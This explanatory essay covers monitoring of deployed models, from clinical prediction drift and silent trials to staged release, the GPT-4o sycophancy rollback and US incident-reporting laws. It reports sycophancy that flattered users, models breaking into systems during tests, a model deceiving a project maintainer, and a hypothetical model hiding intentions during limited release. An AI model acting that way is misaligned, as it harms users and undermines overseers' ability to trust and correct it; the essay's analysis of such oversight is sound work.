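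The two rates probably moved apart because patients became riskier while their care improved. Patients were older on average and more had recently had a heart attack, which raises the predicted risk. Better surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare may also have made surgeons more willing to operate, but the model could not account for these improvements.

Other kinds of models also drift. Van Calster and colleagues describe how researchers used 2003 records from US veterans' hospitals to build several models that predict kidney injury, including regressions, random forests and neural networks. By 2012 the injury rate had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, so a hospital that tracked only that measure would have missed the overestimation.

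A chatbot can drift faster because its developer also changes the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT within a year of its launch. A customer who tested GPT-4o at launch would have been using a noticeably different system a year later.

### When predictions change the outcome

Using a model can also change the data people later use to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

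A useful model can appear inaccurate because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of dangerously low blood pressure without treatment. Doctors treat them all and prevent half of the cases, so 20 patients have the problem instead of 40. The model now seems to overstate the risk twofold. If the hospital adjusts it to predict 20%, doctors may stop treating similar patients, and the rate could return to 40%.

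A harmful model can appear accurate. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives a transplant patient with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't get one and dies. After several years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model on its own records, and the predicted survival for these patients falls to zero. The model's calibration would look excellent, although some of the patients might have lived with the treatment.

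Comparing predictions with outcomes can't distinguish these cases from ordinary success or failure. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning some hospitals or teams to work without the model, but the model may be out of date by the time such a trial ends. An easier check is to record how often staff act on the predictions. If they nearly always do, an apparent overestimate of risk may mean that the treatment is working.

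The same ambiguity could affect a chatbot's safety filter. If the filter blocks attackers so reliably that they give up, harmful requests will become rare, and the filter may look unnecessary. To find out whether it is, the developer would have to weaken it for some users, which would be hard to justify for the most dangerous requests.

### Local tests and multi-site tests

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, then repeat the test at intervals and retune the model when necessary. They object that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, rather than because they resemble the places where hospitals will use the model. Many clinical models also use information about how a hospital runs,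 so Youssef and colleagues question how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

Recurring local tests address drift and differences between sites. They can also measure how staff respond to a prediction, which varies between hospitals. Epic's decision to tune its sepsis model for each hospital follows similar reasoning.

A hospital that relies on local tests alone needs many patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, that means 5,000 to 10,000 patients. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year would need two and a half to five years to collect them, and by then its patients or the model might have changed. Results from other sites would give the hospital a prediction interval immediately.

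A multi-site study can also show that a model depends on a particular scanner or type of patient, which a single hospital may not be able to discover from its own records. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend testing across many sites, then testing locally before use, then monitoring. This seems better than using only one kind of test, because the multi-site study gives the range of performance a hospital should expect and the local test shows where the hospital falls in that range.

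Hospitals often don't follow this advice. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found signs that models were in clinical use without a strategy for updating them. A second review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice, so medicine provides reasons to monitor models but few documented examples of how to do it.

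### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model scores real patients as they arrive, but the staff treating them don't see the scores. The model can't affect their care, so mistakes do no harm and the feedback loops described above can't start.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, used this method at a children's hospital in Toronto. Their model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones would need surgery. On a random fifth of its original data, it had an AUROC of 0.90. In the silent trial, on 523 kidneys scanned between August and December 2020, the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery, and its AUROC was 0.50.

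The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, which can look the same to a person. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

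The researchers had used the first silent trial to repair the model, so that trial could no longer serve as an independent test. They retrained the model on all the data so far and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.91. At their chosen threshold, the model still flagged almost half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. Youssef and colleagues also suggest tuning models on data from a silent phase. A hospital that does so then needs new cases to test the tuned model independently.

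A silent trial can also expose a mistake in how researchers chose patients for the original study. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside medical records, gives the example of a study that excludes patients because of something recorded only after the model would have made its prediction. A live system can't exclude those patients, because that information hasn't been recorded yet.

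Silent trials are usually less thorough than the Toronto one. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what clinicians found in the patients. Even a careful silent trial can't show whether patients would do better if staff saw the scores.

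A chatbot developer could send a copy of each live request to a new model while users see only the old model's reply. This resembles OpenAI's replay of old conversations, but it uses current requests and can run on the same software as the product. It would probably catch faults like the one in Toronto. It works best for a safety filter, which can record which messages it would have blocked while letting them through. It works less well for long conversations, because the user's next message responds to the old model's reply. The developer would have to simulate an agent's actions, since two agents can't both send the same payment.

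### Staged release and fixed measurements

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small share of users and widens access if the results are good. Choosing those users at random allows a fair comparison with everyone still on the old model. Both groups use the product in the same week, so an event such as a tax deadline affects them equally.

A release stage of a few days can reveal common problems but not rare ones. With ten million conversations a day, a stage covering 1% of them would include 100,000 a day. A failure that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times on the first day. One that occurs once in a million would appear about once every ten days, and by the rule of three, it would take a month without a case to show that the rate was no higher than one in a million.

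As with OpenAI's forecasts, the sampling method, the grader and the list of behaviours all need to stay the same. A threshold for withdrawing the model should also allow for chance. Suppose a developer grades 100,000 conversations a day, tracks 20 behaviours, and expects 20 cases of each. If an alarm goes off whenever a daily count exceeds 30, each behaviour will cause a false alarm about once in 74 days. Across all 20 behaviours, that is about one every four days, and staff may start to ignore them. If the alarm goes off at 40 cases instead, false alarms come less than once in two years across all 20 behaviours. A behaviour whose true rate had doubled would still set it off on about half of days, so the developer would usually notice within two or three days.

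These figures assume that cases are independent. If a few users each produce dozens of failures, counts will vary more, and the developer should count affected users instead. Setting the threshold before release also makes it harder to explain away a bad result once the product is popular. The threshold is useful only if the developer can still switch back to the old model.

Customers can do the equivalent of local validation. A law firm could keep a few hundred past requests with answers its lawyers have checked, and run them whenever the developer changes the model or the firm changes its database. It should regularly add recent requests, because the old ones will stop resembling its work. The firm knows what a correct memo looks like, and the developer usually doesn't. OpenAI's published forecasts also excluded business accounts. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that, for public agencies,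 existing law on performance measurement and procurement provides the authority to require continuing evaluation.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had tested the update in several ways, including on real users.

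The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings tend to favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the measurements than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

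OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained that the model had become sycophantic, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports. OpenAI monitored feedback and its own internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the rollback was complete about five days after the release began. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

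Commenting on OpenAI's account, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the testers. That is fair in hindsight, but the testers' vague feeling is hard to use as a rule. To know how much weight it deserved, OpenAI would need a record of how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine.

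The A/B test has a clearer lesson for staged release, which is that a larger test would not have fixed the problem. It would have measured more precisely how much users liked the new model, but they liked some answers that were bad for them. OpenAI had also trained the model on users' ratings and then relied partly on ratings to judge it, so the fault that training had introduced tended to improve the model's test results. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A short test of immediate reactions would miss those changes too.

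OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process, and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" stage for users who want to give direct feedback. Volunteers are less representative than randomly chosen users, but they know they are using a new version and can describe what is wrong with it. A developer could use randomly chosen users to measure how often known problems occur, and volunteers to find problems it isn't yet measuring.

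### Missing outcomes and missing access

The rollback was fast partly because users could see the problem, but many failures are less obvious. A hospital usually finds out whether a patient developed sepsis, but a chatbot developer seldom learns whether someone followed the chatbot's medical advice or what happened next. A person who received bad advice may not return. A developer can track substitutes for the outcome, such as ratings, complaints and an automated grader's labels, for years without knowing how many people were harmed.

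Outcome data on medical AI are also limited. HealthDay (2026) reported an analysis of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, and only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial. A chatbot developer could collect better evidence by following up a random sample of consenting users, or by working with customers who record outcomes, such as clinics.

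People outside the company see even less. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Holz credited them for reporting it but pointed out that nobody outside those labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened (*Who checks what AI can do?*). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that external evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. By September 2026, key companies had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). For monitoring, the most useful access would be to a random sample of traffic or to the rates themselves, measured by a method outsiders can check.

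Downloaded models are the largest gap in monitoring. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the internal numbers needed to run it, people can use the model on their own computers. The developer then has no conversations to sample, can't tell whether someone has removed the safeguards, and can't recall the copies. If it first offered the model through its own service for some months, it would see common failures, but not what people do once they can modify the model.

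### Severe and irreversible harms

The main objection to relying on monitoring is that it finds harm only after it has happened. That may be acceptable for a flattering chatbot, which OpenAI could roll back, but not for a model that helps someone release a biological weapon. To show from experience alone that such a disaster happens less than once a year, a developer would need about three years without one.

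OpenAI similarly tests for known severe risks before launch and relies on real use to help reveal subtler or emerging problems, such as changes in tone.

Supporters of staged release can reply that a developer needn't expose everyone at once. Suppose a fault would seriously harm one user in 100,000. It would harm 5,000 people in a release to 500 million users, but only 50 in a stage limited to 1% of them. If the developer notices the fault during that stage, it prevents 99% of the harm. Early stages can also limit what a model may do, for example by letting an agent draft payments but not send them. And they can reveal near misses, such as an attacker who gets past one safeguard but not the next, so that the developer can repair the first before anyone is hurt.

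This reply works well when harm grows with the number of users, but it is much weaker when a single misuse is enough to cause serious harm. If 1,000 of the 500 million users wanted to build a weapon, releasing the model first to a random 1% would give about ten of them access. A developer can avoid this by choosing trusted users for the first stage, as Anthropic did by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to its cybersecurity partners. But those users are a very different deployment context from the public, so months of safe use by security professionals provide little evidence of what criminals would do with the same model.

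A model that hides bad intentions could treat the limited first stage of a release as another test and wait for wider release before acting on them. Tracking near misses helps only if severe failures give some warning. The case for releasing a model despite severe risks must therefore rest mainly on evidence gathered beforehand about what the model can do and how well its safeguards withstand attack. Staged release can add to that case by exposing weak safeguards early, but a first month without incidents is poor evidence that a catastrophe won't happen.

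### Legal duties after release

Three US states now have laws that require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025), and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The details for California and New York come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The reporting deadlines for Illinois come from a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft, and the official summary reproduced in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) confirms the duties to report incidents and undergo audits.

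| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours from learning of it |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
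| Annual outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |

California and New York use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require harm that has already happened: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

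The GPT-4o update would not have qualified as a reportable incident under these laws. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project probably wouldn't have either, because it caused no known injury and the model tried to deceive the project's maintainer rather than Anthropic. The laws therefore cover very few of the near misses that would give early warning.

Large developers in both states must also send regulators summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. Both laws exempt these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests, although New York's office will publish anonymised totals each year from 2028. Neither law requires a developer to measure ordinary failures in actual use.

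According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment under the California and New York laws, since both definitions include making a model available to others for copying. But the deadlines for reporting an incident start when the developer discovers it or has reason to believe one has occurred. If someone misuses a downloaded copy on a private computer, the developer may never find out.
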